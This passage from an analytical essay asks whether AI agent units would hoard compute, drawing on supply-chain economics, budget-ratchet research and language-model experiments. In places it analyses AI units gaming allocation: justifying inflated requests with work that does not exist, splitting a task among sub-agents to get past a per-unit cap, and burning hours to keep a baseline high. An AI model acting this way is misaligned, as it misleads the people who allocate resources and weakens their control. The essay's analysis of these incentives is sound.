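The charge of hoarding is weakest when a hundred units all fear the same shortfall and the fear is accurate. Their needs can rise together because a new version of the model uses more tokens on every task, or because all the units have month-end deadlines. A reserve then has to cover all of them at once, and if their needs are fully correlated, sharing saves nothing. The charge is strongest when the units' risks are unrelated, because 2,700 of their 3,000 spare hours are then unnecessary if the units can share freely.

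Correlated shortfalls justify only the part of the excess that comes from units not sharing their spare hours. If an hour is worth $5 elsewhere, each unit should hold about 13.5 spare hours even at full correlation, or 1,350 across the firm. The other 1,650 hours would still be excess, because the units ignored what those hours were worth elsewhere.

The director can estimate the correlation from how much the units' total recorded need varies from week to week. She can't get it from their requests, because every unit asks for 130 hours every week whether or not their needs move together. Half a year of weekly totals would give her the standard deviation to within about 14%, which is easily enough to distinguish 200 hours from 1,100. But if the units' needs move together only in an emergency, half a year without one will make them look independent.

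### A hundred warnings from one forecast

Correlated needs can still do harm because requests arrive together. Suppose the director sets a shared reserve of 300 hours, assuming that units' needs are independent, when the true correlation is 0.3. The firm will run short in about 39 weeks out of 100 instead of the expected 7. In those weeks, many units will ask for more hours at once, when the reserve is empty and the director has the least time to compare their claims. If units expect her to ration the hours, they may also deliberately inflate their requests.

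The second harm is that the director can mistake one repeated forecast for ten separate pieces of evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that compute needs will surge next week, and ten units warn her of a surge. Each unit gives such a warning 60% of the time when a surge is coming and 40% of the time when it isn't, so one warning multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten independent warnings would raise the probability to about 86%. But if all ten units are repeating one forecast, she has learned only as much as from a single warning, and the probability is about 14%. She would be wrong to treat the number of warnings as a reason to rent extra hours.

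Unlike correlated needs, correlated forecasting errors raise the total requested without raising the total needed. If each of 100 units has a forecast that is typically off by 10 hours, the firm's total is typically off by 100 hours when the errors are independent and by 1,000 when they are identical. A shared reserve can absorb a 100-hour error much more easily.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

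Different models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying a better model from another supplier may therefore add less variety than the director expects.

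Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer will attract people as well as models. Kim and colleagues also tested models on real résumés, in a simulated job market where each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even when 20 firms each picked a model at random, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible method would reject, so shared error explains only part of the gap.

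Forecasting is closer to what a unit does when it estimates its hours. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions about future events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

The correlation shows how little extra opinions add. If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

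n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a hundred are worth about 1.3. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth nearly five.

The 0.77 isn't a pure measure of shared bias, because Spiro computed each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if all they shared was ignorance of the answers. Units in a firm also see different tasks and logs, which should make their errors less alike, but running on the same model should make them more alike.

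All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If units overestimated the chance of a shortage in the same way, all their requests would be too large, and comparing the requests with each other would not reveal the mistake.

### Agents that compete for a limited resource

Two papers from 2026 tested what happens when AI agents decide independently whether to use a resource that can't serve all of them. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 experiments with three or four agents. In each round, an agent either requested one unit or held back. Agents were rewarded for requesting if total requests stayed within capacity, and for holding back otherwise. They knew the capacity, the number of agents and recent demand, but could not communicate.

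With four agents and capacity for two, large models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and small models in 53.8%. If each agent had requested at random half the time, three or four would have requested in 5 of the 16 equally likely combinations, overloading the system in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs with large and small models also differed in other ways, such as the personalities in the agents' instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

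With three agents and capacity for one, agents told to be cautious caused overload in 25% of rounds, while those told to be optimistic caused it in 89%.

Mori and Johnson explain the overload mainly by correlation, arguing that agents that reason alike from the same history request at the same time. The evidence for this is weak. By their own measure of diversity, the choices of agents in groups with the same personality were close to uncorrelated from round to round. Four agents that each requested independently about 74% of the time would also overload the system in 72.5% of rounds. The simplest explanation is therefore that the agents asked too often, which could cause the overload without any correlation.

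The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its large-model, four-agent experiments in a group whose members contributed to overload in about 21% of rounds on average. But a round is overloaded only if at least three of the four agents make requests, so if these were the experiments with 72.5% overload, the average should be at least 54%.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested seven agents at capacities from one to six. The agents ran on very small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and did not know the capacity. Each model predicted the next round's demand from recent rounds, and a weighted coin flip based on that prediction decided whether the agent made a request.

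A firm worried about shared errors might spread its units over several models. Johnson found that model diversity increased overload when the resource was scarce, roughly when it could serve fewer than half the agents, and that diversity combined with learning brought overload close to zero when the resource was plentiful. On this evidence, diversifying could increase overload when a firm is short of compute.

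Johnson describes his best-performing group under scarcity as identical models, but its agents flipped independent coins, weighted so that expected demand equalled capacity. That group's result shows how well suitable randomness works, but it is weak evidence of how copies of one model would behave. When identical agents could also learn from their results, they performed worst of all under scarcity. Diverse agents that learned did better than these identical learners, though worse than the agents that flipped coins.

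If the example firm held 11,000 hours, it could give 130 hours to 84 of its units, which would put it on the plentiful side of Johnson's dividing line. But seven tiny models making yes-or-no choices are a poor basis for planning a hundred units' budgets. Mori and Johnson suggest a remedy that doesn't depend on the mix of models, which is to let models set the general policy and leave individual decisions to chance. The director could assign each unit a random day for work that can wait, so that a shared forecast doesn't send them all to the reserve on the same morning. The firm would still need the larger reserve if every unit had urgent work at once, because that work can't wait for an assigned day.

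## Inflated requests when supply is rationed

Suppose one of the example firm's managers has 80 spare GPU-hours to give out this week, and each of its ten units needs 10. If they all ask for 10 and the manager divides the hours in proportion to the requests, each unit gets 8. A unit that understands this rule can get the 10 it needs by asking for 12.9. The requests then total 102.9 hours, and the other nine units get about 7.8 each.

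The other nine can make the same calculation. If every unit asks for 12.9 hours, each still gets 8, but the manager now sees requests for 129 hours, so a real shortfall of 20 hours looks like one of 49. Each request has become a phantom order, meaning that the unit asks for more than it needs because it expects rationing. The extra 2.9 hours are not an honest buffer, because they don't cover a need that might arise.

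The inflation can continue, because once the others ask for 12.9, a unit has to ask for about 16.5 to get its 10. Each further round multiplies the request by 9/7. After five rounds every unit asks for about 35 hours and still gets 8. If the firm caps each request at 20, every unit will eventually ask for 20, and the manager will no longer be able to tell a unit that needs 10 from one that needs 15.

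Charging for hours discourages inflated requests only if supply might turn out to be ample. Suppose a unit pays $5 for each hour it receives and loses $20 for each hour it needs but doesn't get. If supply is short, requesting one more hour gets it about 0.7 of an hour that it needs, a gain of about $10.50. If supply is ample, it pays $5 for an hour it can't use. Inflating the request is worthwhile whenever the chance of a shortage is above about a third. If the unit can cancel for free, inflating is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of a shortage.

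### Four causes of the bullwhip effect

In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) call this contest the rationing game and list it as one of four causes of the bullwhip effect, the tendency of orders to vary more at each step away from the final customer. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, but Procter & Gamble found that distributors' nappy orders swung widely and its own orders to suppliers swung even more.

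One cause of inflated orders is that sellers treat each order as a sign of future demand. Suppose a shop sells 100 crates a week and keeps two weeks' sales in stock. When sales rise to 110, it orders 130 crates, 110 to replace what it sold and 20 to raise its stock. A wholesaler with the same rule sees its sales rise from 100 to 130 and orders 190. The wholesaler's supplier then orders 370. If customers keep buying 110 crates a week, the shop next orders 110, the wholesaler orders 70, and the supplier orders nothing.

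Buyers also save up their orders. A shop that orders once a month sends its supplier one large order and then nothing until the next month. Price changes have a similar effect, because buyers stock up during a discount and then stop buying for a while. The fourth cause is the rationing game, in which buyers order more during a shortage and much less when it ends.

Lee and colleagues show that all four causes of the bullwhip effect can result from sensible decisions by each buyer, so the effect doesn't depend on anyone panicking. In this respect it resembles the aggregation argument. But an organization hoards only if it holds too much for a long time, whereas the bullwhip effect concerns how much orders vary. Orders can vary widely even when their average is exactly right.

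### Which allocation rules reward inflation

In *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, Cachon and Lariviere (1999) studied a supplier with limited capacity and several retailers that knew their own needs better than the supplier did. They proved that a broad class of allocation rules leads retailers to order more than they want, while another class leads them to order exactly what they need.

The following table compares three rules. Five units need 6 hours each and five need 14, for a total of 100, but the manager has only 80. An equal cut takes the same number of hours off every request. An equal cap limits every unit to the same maximum, which the manager sets so that the grants add up to 80.

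| Rule | A unit that needs 6 gets | A unit that needs 14 gets | Request that would get one of the larger units its 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to requests | 4.8 | 11.2 | 18.2 |
| Equal cut | 4 | 12 | 16.2 |
| Equal cap | 6 | 10 | None |

The equal cap removes the reason to exaggerate. A unit that wants more than the cap gets the same 10 hours whether it asks for 14 or 40, and a unit that wants less already gets everything it asks for.

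However, Cachon and Lariviere proved that no rule that makes retailers order truthfully also maximizes their combined profit. Suppose a unit's loss grows with the square of its shortfall, so that being 4 hours short is four times as bad as being 2 hours short. Under the equal cut, all ten units are 2 hours short, and the losses add up to 40. Under the equal cap, five units are 4 hours short, and the losses add up to 80. The equal cut does the least damage when every unit is honest, but it gives units a reason to inflate their requests.

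AI units can get around the equal cap by splitting a task among sub-agents, which would be harder for a shop. Suppose one of the ten units that each need 10 hours splits its task between two sub-agents that each ask for 5. Both requests are below the cap, so the unit gets its full 10 hours and the other nine get about 7.8 each, just as if it had exaggerated. The manager can prevent this by setting one cap for each task, however many agents work on it.

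### People in the beer game

Researchers usually study the bullwhip effect with the beer game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next one up. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and players pay for every case in stock and more for every case they owe.

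*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1989) describes games in which customers bought four cases of beer a week for four weeks and eight a week from then on. Orders swung up and down for months, and teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a good ordering rule. Sterman estimated that players took account of only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. When their shelves were still empty, they ordered again before the earlier orders had arrived.

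A unit in the example firm could do this if its grants took two days to arrive. On Monday it asks for 10 hours. On Tuesday it still has none, so it asks for 10 more, and on Thursday it holds 20. Both messages are true, but the unit has asked twice to meet the same need.

The beer game is weaker evidence about the rationing game because each supplier has only one customer, so no player can gain at a rival's expense by ordering more. The swings in orders come mostly from delays and from players forgetting orders they have already placed.

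### Language models in the beer game

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models. They ran 32 games of 20 weeks for each arrangement, with random customer demand of 0 to 8 cases a week. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all produced the bullwhip effect, with order variance increasing by 74% to 82%. Using an analysis like Sterman's, the researchers also found that the models gave too little weight to orders already on their way.

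Replacing only the wholesaler, distributor or factory agent with a stronger model lowered that agent's own costs but raised the chain's total costs. Jiang and colleagues call this self-interested behaviour, but the game scored each agent on its own costs, so the agents were doing what the researchers had asked. A firm that scores units on their own tasks sets up the same conflict.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in all five models they tested in *AIM-Bench*. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) varied the agents' attitude to risk. The variance of the manufacturer's orders was 109 times the starting level with neutral agents and more than 54,000 times with cautious ones. If the starting level is the variance of customer demand, the cautious manufacturer's orders typically differed from their average by about 600 cases, although customers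 never bought more than 8 a week and no stage could handle more than 20. The researchers had defined cautious agents as ones that over-order to avoid running out, so the direction of the result was built in, but hardly its size.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each model to measure how much a team's costs vary when nothing in the game changes.

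| Model in all four roles | Average total cost | Costliest of 30 runs | Cost change with a hard budget for each agent | Cost change when all agents saw customers' demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | −25% | −18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | −41% | −25% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | −3% | −7% |

GPT-5 mini's costs averaged a third less than those of student teams at Georgia Tech, but a firm that tried it once could have had the run that cost 8,644, well above the students' average. Even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, orders varied from run to run, most of all at the factory end. Taking the most common of 10 or 100 answers for each order didn't fix this, which suggests that the models lacked a sound ordering rule and that the variation wasn't just occasional bad luck.

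Training fixed most of the problem. After reinforcement learning on simulated games, which strengthens decisions that lead to lower costs, Qwen-3 4B's average cost fell to 952 and its costliest run to 1,353. Long and colleagues then trained four separate models, one for each role, on that role's own costs. Orders became only slightly steadier, and extreme ones remained. The successful training also scored each agent on its own costs, so this result doesn't show that agents need to learn from the chain's total costs. But the successful training taught one shared model all four roles, and learning what the other roles face may have mattered more than the score.

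Experiments have given mixed results on whether sharing information helps. All four models that Jiang and colleagues tested ordered more steadily once each agent could see the others' stocks and backlogs. With GPT-5 in every role, average order variance fell from 31.4 to 13.7. Zhao and colleagues also found large reductions. By contrast, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reports a clear reduction in only 2 of 11 older models, although one passage of its appendix reports a reduction for a third model. With GPT-4, the retailer and wholesaler became steadier, but the distributor and factory did not. Wang and colleagues found that sharing steadied cautious agents but made risk-seeking retailers and wholesalers more erratic.

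The disagreement is probably due in part to differences in the kind of information shared. Long and colleagues found that telling every agent what customers had just bought lowered costs for every model. The stronger models did better with that latest figure alone than with five weeks of history and a volatility analysis added, and sharing stock levels often made the swings worse. It therefore makes sense for a director to start by showing units one accurate number about actual use. In a rationing game, though, accurate information removes the reason to exaggerate requests only when supply is ample, and news of a real shortage confirms that reason.

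All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may order better. None of the beer games tested whether models exaggerate their orders to beat a rival, so they provide evidence of honest over-ordering but little about phantom orders.

### The memory-chip shortage of 2026

Companies do play the rationing game with real goods. In January 2026, when demand from AI data centres had made memory chips scarce, Nikkei Asia reported, citing unnamed sources, that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had begun to examine orders more closely. The chipmakers were asking buyers to disclose their end customers and order volumes to make sure that the demand was genuine. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026), which summarizes the Nikkei report, also cites a Korean report that Samsung's stock of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, had fallen to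 about six weeks of supply, compared with the typical 10 to 12.

Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, said that he had seen five earlier upswings in memory chips and that double-booking increased in every severe shortage. According to Thairath's *Memory Chip Market Enters Crisis Mode Amid Severe Shortage* (2026), he compared the buyers to air travellers who find one airline full and book with another, so that total bookings rise even though the number of people who want to fly stays the same.

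His comparison also shows a weakness in the chipmakers' checks. Each airline checking its own list sees a real passenger with a real reason to travel. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding* notes that the three companies are investigating their customers independently. A phone maker that orders the same chips from two of them can show each a real end customer, and neither will find the duplicate unless the buyer also discloses its other order. The director of the example firm has an easier job because she can see every compute pool a unit might request from.

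Chipmakers have good reason to care about inflated orders. Tom's Hardware recounts that during the pandemic, buyers overbooked and built up stockpiles while chipmakers invested in new production lines. When demand fell, buyers drew on their stockpiles. By the end of 2022, memory sales had dropped by almost a third, and manufacturers then cut production.

### How phantom orders become holdings

A phantom order isn't hoarding by itself, since the buyer holds nothing until someone fills it. By contrast, the socialist factories Kornai described held real stockpiles of steel because they feared shortages. In the opening example, the ten units ask for 129 hours but hold only 80, which is 20 fewer than they need.

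The units would hold too much if the firm filled their requests later. If the unmet requests stay open, and the manager receives 49 more hours the following week that a program hands out automatically, the ten units will hold 129 hours and need 100. The memory buyers' pandemic stockpiles probably began in much the same way, as deliveries caught up with orders that no longer matched need. Firms can avoid this by letting unfilled requests expire, so that units have to ask again based on what they need now.

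The excess lasts longer if the approver treats inflated requests as a forecast. Suppose the director sees a shortfall of 49 hours and signs a year's contract for that many extra hours a week. She now has 129 hours a week, but the units no longer need to compete, so their requests fall back to 100. The other 29 hours a week cost about $7,500 over the year at $5 each, though she could still sell them or move them to other teams.

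Some of the middlemen in the chip market come closer to hoarding in the ordinary sense. Zhao said that they had stockpiled large quantities to resell at higher prices, and he expected them to release the chips by the end of 2026, when new capacity came online. (Tom's Hardware expected the new production lines to matter only in 2027 or 2028.) These stocks are real and keep chips from other buyers. But a speculator's owners want the stock, so it isn't excessive for their purposes and wouldn't count as organizational hoarding under the definition, though a law against accumulating scarce goods might well forbid it.

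Experiments can partly test whether AI approvers would build for phantom demand. Zhang and colleagues had models play a 2011 game by Özer and colleagues, in which a buyer with private information sends a supplier a forecast and the supplier chooses how much capacity to build. The buyer earns 25 for each unit sold and pays nothing for unused capacity, so it gains if the supplier builds more. The supplier pays 60 for each unit of capacity and receives 75 for each unit sold. Because idle capacity is so expensive, even a supplier who fully trusted the forecast should build 45 units fewer than it predicts.

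In theory the supplier should ignore the buyer's forecast, since any buyer would exaggerate. But all 11 models sent higher forecasts when the true outlook was better, and ten of them built more capacity when they received higher forecasts. Qwen-72B, one of the larger models, often built more than complete trust would justify. The test suggests that a model in the director's place may respond to inflated requests by building too much. It doesn't show whether the buyers exaggerated, because a buyer that added 50 to every forecast would get the same result as an honest one.

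Extra capacity isn't always a mistake. Cachon and Lariviere found that a supplier may build more under a rule that encourages inflated orders than under one that produces honest ones, and that switching to the honest rule can lower profits for the supplier and even the retailers. In their setting, retailers want more capacity than would suit the supplier alone. The director's units have the same owners as she does, so she faces no such conflict and gains nothing from a rule that misleads her into building.

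### Whether an inflated request is reasonable

The unit needs 10 hours for its task but asks for 12.9 because it knows that asking for 10 will get it only 8. If everyone understands that requests are bids for a share, 12.9 is the right bid and a reasonable request for that unit.

In most firms, a unit that runs short doesn't bid for hours but sends its manager an estimate of the remaining work and asks for the hours to do it. A unit that needs 10 hours could justify a request for 12.9 only by claiming work that doesn't exist. Its aim of getting 10 hours is reasonable, but the message is false, and a manager who checked the estimate against the unit's logs would be right to refuse. A unit that forgets its pending request and asks again is honest, but its second request isn't locally reasonable either, since it had the information to know that the first was pending.

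Phantom orders therefore support the aggregation argument only in firms that treat requests as bids, and even there the requests alone don't raise the total the units hold. With 80 hours available, the ten units hold 80, however much they request. The firm ends up with too much only when an approver adds capacity, and she can check actual use before approving more. The approver objection is stronger here than for honest buffers, where the reasons in the requests are true and checking them reveals nothing wrong.

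She could also ignore requests during a shortage and divide the hours according to past use, as Lee and colleagues recommend. A unit then gains nothing by asking for more, but if it expects this rule, it has a reason to use hours it doesn't need while supply is still ample.

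## Budgets that start from last year's figure

Dividing hours according to past use means each unit's next grant starts from what it used before. Many organizations budget this way even when nothing is scarce. The starting amount is called the baseline, and it is usually what the spender received or spent last time.

Aaron Wildavsky described the practice in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), a book about how US federal agencies got their money. He found that officials rarely reconsidered an agency's whole budget. They treated last year's amount as a base the agency could expect to keep, and argued about the increase. Wildavsky thought this was mostly sensible, because nobody could reassess the worth of every federal programme each year, and people fought less over small changes than they would have if every past agreement had been reopened.

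Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky (1966), in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*, tested the idea on the budgets of 56 non-defence agencies from 1947 to 1963. Simple formulas fitted most of them well. In one, an agency asks for roughly the same percentage above its last appropriation every year. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because if an agency's needs change slowly, last year's budget will predict this year's even if Congress examines every dollar.

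Sometimes the law requires the comparison with last year. Texas county judges must itemize their budgets so that readers can compare proposed spending, as clearly as practicable, with what the county spent on the same purposes the year before. A reader can easily spot an increase in such a budget, but an item on which the county has overspent for ten years will show no change.

### A baseline that only rises

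Suppose the example firm's director reviews baselines once a month. Each unit's use still averages 100 GPU-hours a week, with a standard deviation of 20 and no upward trend. A unit that needs more than its baseline in some week may rent the extra hours. At each review, if a unit's use in the latest week was above its baseline, the director raises the baseline to match. Otherwise she leaves it alone.

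The baseline is then the highest use she has seen so far. Its expected value after n reviews is

100 + 20 × m(n),

where m(n) is the average of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Reviews so far | m(n) | Expected baseline for one unit | Total for a hundred units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 | 11,100 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 121 | 12,100 |
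| 12 | 1.63 | 133 | 13,300 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 145 | 14,500 |

After a year, the firm holds slightly more than the 13,000 hours it started with in the first example, even though this time no unit has asked for a buffer and the work hasn't changed.

Every increase is based on a week in which the unit really used that much. At the twelfth review, each of the twelve weeks is equally likely to be the highest, so a unit has one chance in twelve of setting a new record. About eight of the hundred units do, by about ten hours each, so the director examines about 86 hours. She could check all of them against the logs and find them correct, but she doesn't look at the base of about 13,200 hours.

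Now suppose the baseline can also fall. If the latest use was above the baseline, she moves the baseline a fraction u of the way towards it, and if it was below, a fraction d of the way. If u and d are equal, the expected baseline stays at 100 however many reviews she holds, and she can add a fixed buffer of 10 hours on top. If u is larger than d, the baseline settles above 100. The following figures assume that she moves it only a little at each review.

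| How much faster the baseline rises than it falls (u/d) | Where it settles |
|---|---|
| Equally fast | 100 hours |
| Twice as fast | 106 hours |
| Four times as fast | 111 hours |
| Ten times as fast | 118 hours |
| It never falls | No limit |

A rule that favours increases can be reasonable, provided something also lowers the baseline. If an hour is worth $5 elsewhere, each unit should hold 110 to 113 hours, so a baseline that rises four times as fast as it falls ends up about right.

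Even the baseline that never falls grows more and more slowly, because records become rarer. It takes a hundred reviews to reach 150 hours. But growth slows this way only if use stays around 100 hours however many hours the unit holds. If units are instructed to test their software as thoroughly as their hours allow, each will plan enough testing to fill its baseline, and its use will vary around that baseline with the same standard deviation of 20. Half the reviews then add about 16 hours on average and the other half add nothing, so the baseline rises by an average of 8 hours a review. It reaches about 188 hours after the twelfth review and keeps rising at the same rate without limit.

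Letting the baseline fall helps less in that firm. Equal steps up and down would stop the average baseline from rising, but nothing would pull a unit's baseline back towards the 100 hours it needs, because the director measures use, and use now follows the baseline.

### Spending that rises more easily than it falls

Real budgets do seem to rise faster than they fall. Lee and Plummer (2007), in *Budget Adjustments in Response to Spending Variances*, studied the budgets of 1,034 Texas school districts from 1995 to 2002. As they expected, they found evidence that when a district overspent, its budget rose the next year by more than it would have fallen if the district had underspent by the same amount. Some of that difference may be justified. A district may overspend because it has more pupils, who will still be there next year, and underspend because a building project started late.

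Companies' costs behave similarly. Anderson, Banker and Janakiraman (2003), in *Are Selling, General, and Administrative Costs "Sticky"?*, used twenty years of accounts from 7,629 firms. On average, selling, general and administrative costs rose by 0.55% when sales rose by 1%, but fell by only 0.35% when sales fell by 1%. At those rates, a firm whose sales rose by 10% and then returned to their original level would have costs about 2% higher than before. The gap was smaller over longer periods, so a firm wouldn't add another 2% with every cycle.

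Some of this stickiness comes from good management. A company that dismisses staff has to pay severance and hire again if sales recover, so it may do better to wait. The director can stop renting a GPU from one week to the next unless she has signed a long contract, so compute budgets should be easier to cut than payrolls, though someone still has to decide to cut them.

Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied how US federal agencies spend money that expires at the end of the fiscal year. Procurement spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and information technology projects bought in that week had substantially lower quality ratings. The Department of Justice could carry unused technology money into the next year, and its late purchases did not have the same drop in quality.

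Liebman and Mahoney explain the rush this way: agencies hold money back in case something unexpected happens, and when nothing does, they spend what is left before it expires. A unit in the example firm that still has 30 hours on Friday is in the same position, and may as well repeat tests that have already passed. Fear of a smaller budget next year is another possible reason for the rush, but Liebman and Mahoney's explanation doesn't depend on it.

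If the director bases the next baseline on that week's log, the leftover buffer becomes evidence of need. Grants that expire have this drawback, though they otherwise help keep an excess from lasting. She can't store an idle GPU-hour, but she can let the unit carry a credit for it into a later week, as the Department of Justice carried over unspent money. She would need spare capacity, or money to rent it, in case many units used their credits at once.

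### How Weitzman's ratchet differs

Economists also apply the term "ratchet" to output. In *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1979, published in a journal in 1980), Weitzman examined planners who use a firm's current performance to set its later targets, a practice he called "an almost universal feature of economic planning". A manager who does well this year earns a larger bonus now but faces a harder target afterwards.

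Suppose a factory manager earns $10 for every crate above his target, and the planner moves the next target halfway towards whatever he produced. One extra crate raises next year's target by half a crate, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. Each rise lowers his later bonuses. If he discounts future money at 10% a year, those losses are worth $8.33 today, so the extra crate earns him only $1.67. In general, a bonus of b shrinks to

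b × r / (r + λ),

where r is the discount rate and λ is the share of the surplus that the planner adds to the target. With λ at zero he keeps the full $10. The more closely targets follow results, the more reason he has to hide what his factory can do.

Weitzman's target sets what a manager must deliver, so the manager produces less than he could to keep it low. A spending baseline limits what a unit may hold, so a unit that cares about next year uses more than it needs to keep its baseline high.

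Leone and Rock (2002), in *Empirical Tests of Budget Ratcheting*, studied the business units of one large company and found that earnings budgets rose more after a good year than they fell after a bad one. Hwang (2018), in *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect*, explains the reasoning, which is that improvements in earnings tend to last. These budgets were targets for what the units should earn, so the finding doesn't prove that spending budgets only go up or imply that the units held more than they needed.

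Hwang also describes a study by Bouwens and Kroos, in which shop managers with good sales in the first three quarters eased off in the last one and then easily met the next year's target. Other evidence is less favourable to Weitzman. *The Ratchet Effect*, which used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, confirmed that firms raise targets after good performance. But managers who had done well found their next targets easier, so the study rejected the idea that raising targets discourages them. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found strong ratchet effects in an experiment without competition between workers or firms, and almost none once they introduced it. An AI unit cannot leave for another employer, so the example firm lacks that protection.

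A team can face both ratchets at once. Suppose one manager's ten units hold 1,300 hours but need only 1,100 to meet their target of 100 finished tests a week. If the manager returns the spare 200 hours, its baseline falls. If the units use them to run more tests, the target rises. A manager that the director scores on meeting targets does best to keep the hours and either leave them idle or use them for work that nobody counts. With only the spending baseline, the units would at least have a reason to do something useful with the excess.

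The director can weaken both ratchets by comparing each unit with similar ones. Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013), in *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, followed 376 branches of a travel retailer from 2002 to 2006. The company based each branch's sales target partly on the branch's own results and partly on those of comparable branches. Targets rose more where they had been low compared with other branches' results, so a branch could not keep an easy target simply by holding back its own sales.

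The same method works for compute. If the hundred units' needs are independent, their average use in any one week is within 2 hours of 100 about two-thirds of the time. The director can tell from a single week's average that 133 hours is too high, however many records individual units have set. People tend to resist such comparisons by saying that their department is special. *Budget ratcheting and performance* (2011), a study of departments in 23 US Army hospitals, argues that managers can compare departments anyway. It also found that the gap between ratcheted spending and a benchmark affected performance. The comparison fails if every unit fills its grant with unnecessary work, because that inflates the average too.

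### Business spending on AI in 2026

Early in 2026, AI budgets seemed only to rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* explains why overruns like Uber's needn't mean that companies were asking for more. Agents write more text, call tools and run code as part of a task, so a workflow that looks the same as last year's can use far more tokens.

Token spending by Ramp's business customers then slowed, rising 42% in July but only 1.5% over the next two months, according to UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September*. According to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, token volumes kept rising, so the summer holidays can't explain the slowdown. Ramp's economists attribute it mainly to falling prices. In October, spending rose 1.65% while the average price of a million tokens fell 21%, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *New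 Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). If that average is total spending divided by total tokens, companies bought about 29% more tokens than in September. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* describes the same pattern, although Freedom Bunker reports faster spending growth in one week in mid-November, when spending was up 12% and volume up 27% from a month earlier.

When a budget starts from last year's figure, it matters a great deal whether that figure is in dollars or tokens. Ramp's average price fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. A team whose dollar budget stayed the same could buy 69% more tokens by September, and a director who examines only budget increases would not have reviewed the gain. If the baseline had been in tokens, the owners would have kept the saving unless the team made a case for more. Part of the fall in price came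 from customers moving to cheaper models, so 69% more tokens doesn't mean 69% more work.

Ramp's payment data don't show how companies set their budgets. The figures are consistent with companies simply keeping their dollar budgets and letting usage grow, but equally consistent with companies deciding, after careful review, that more use at the same cost was a good bargain.

There are signs that some firms are examining their AI spending closely. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, published in August, said businesses were "hitting their limit on AI spend". A month after Anthropic released Fable 5, its most expensive model, Fable made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from the company. Among the 1% of firms that spend most, monthly spending per employee fell from $9,873 in July to $9,568 in September, then rose to about $10,200 in October. Ramp says this group accounts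 for 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so a few companies' decisions can move the total. The group's temporary drop in spending per employee wouldn't have happened if budgets only rose and companies spent them in full.

The software company Domino Data Lab went further. Its security chief, Chris Talevi, told IT Brew that the company had no limits on use when he joined, and that some employees were running up exorbitant bills. He and the finance chief drew up an annual budget and divided it into monthly allotments for each team and employee, based on the value they expected each to add rather than on past use. The company then let employees approve their own requests, which could in time make budgets depend on past use again.

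Kharazian (2026) argues from the same records, in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, that staff at these companies still start and supervise most of their AI use. These findings are therefore weak evidence about a firm made up of AI units.

### Whether AI units would defend a baseline

A department head who gives back money may lose staff, standing and perhaps a promotion, but an AI unit has none of these to lose, and many units don't last long enough to have another budget. An agent that ignores its budget, like Ramp's coding agents, won't use up leftover hours on Friday to protect it.

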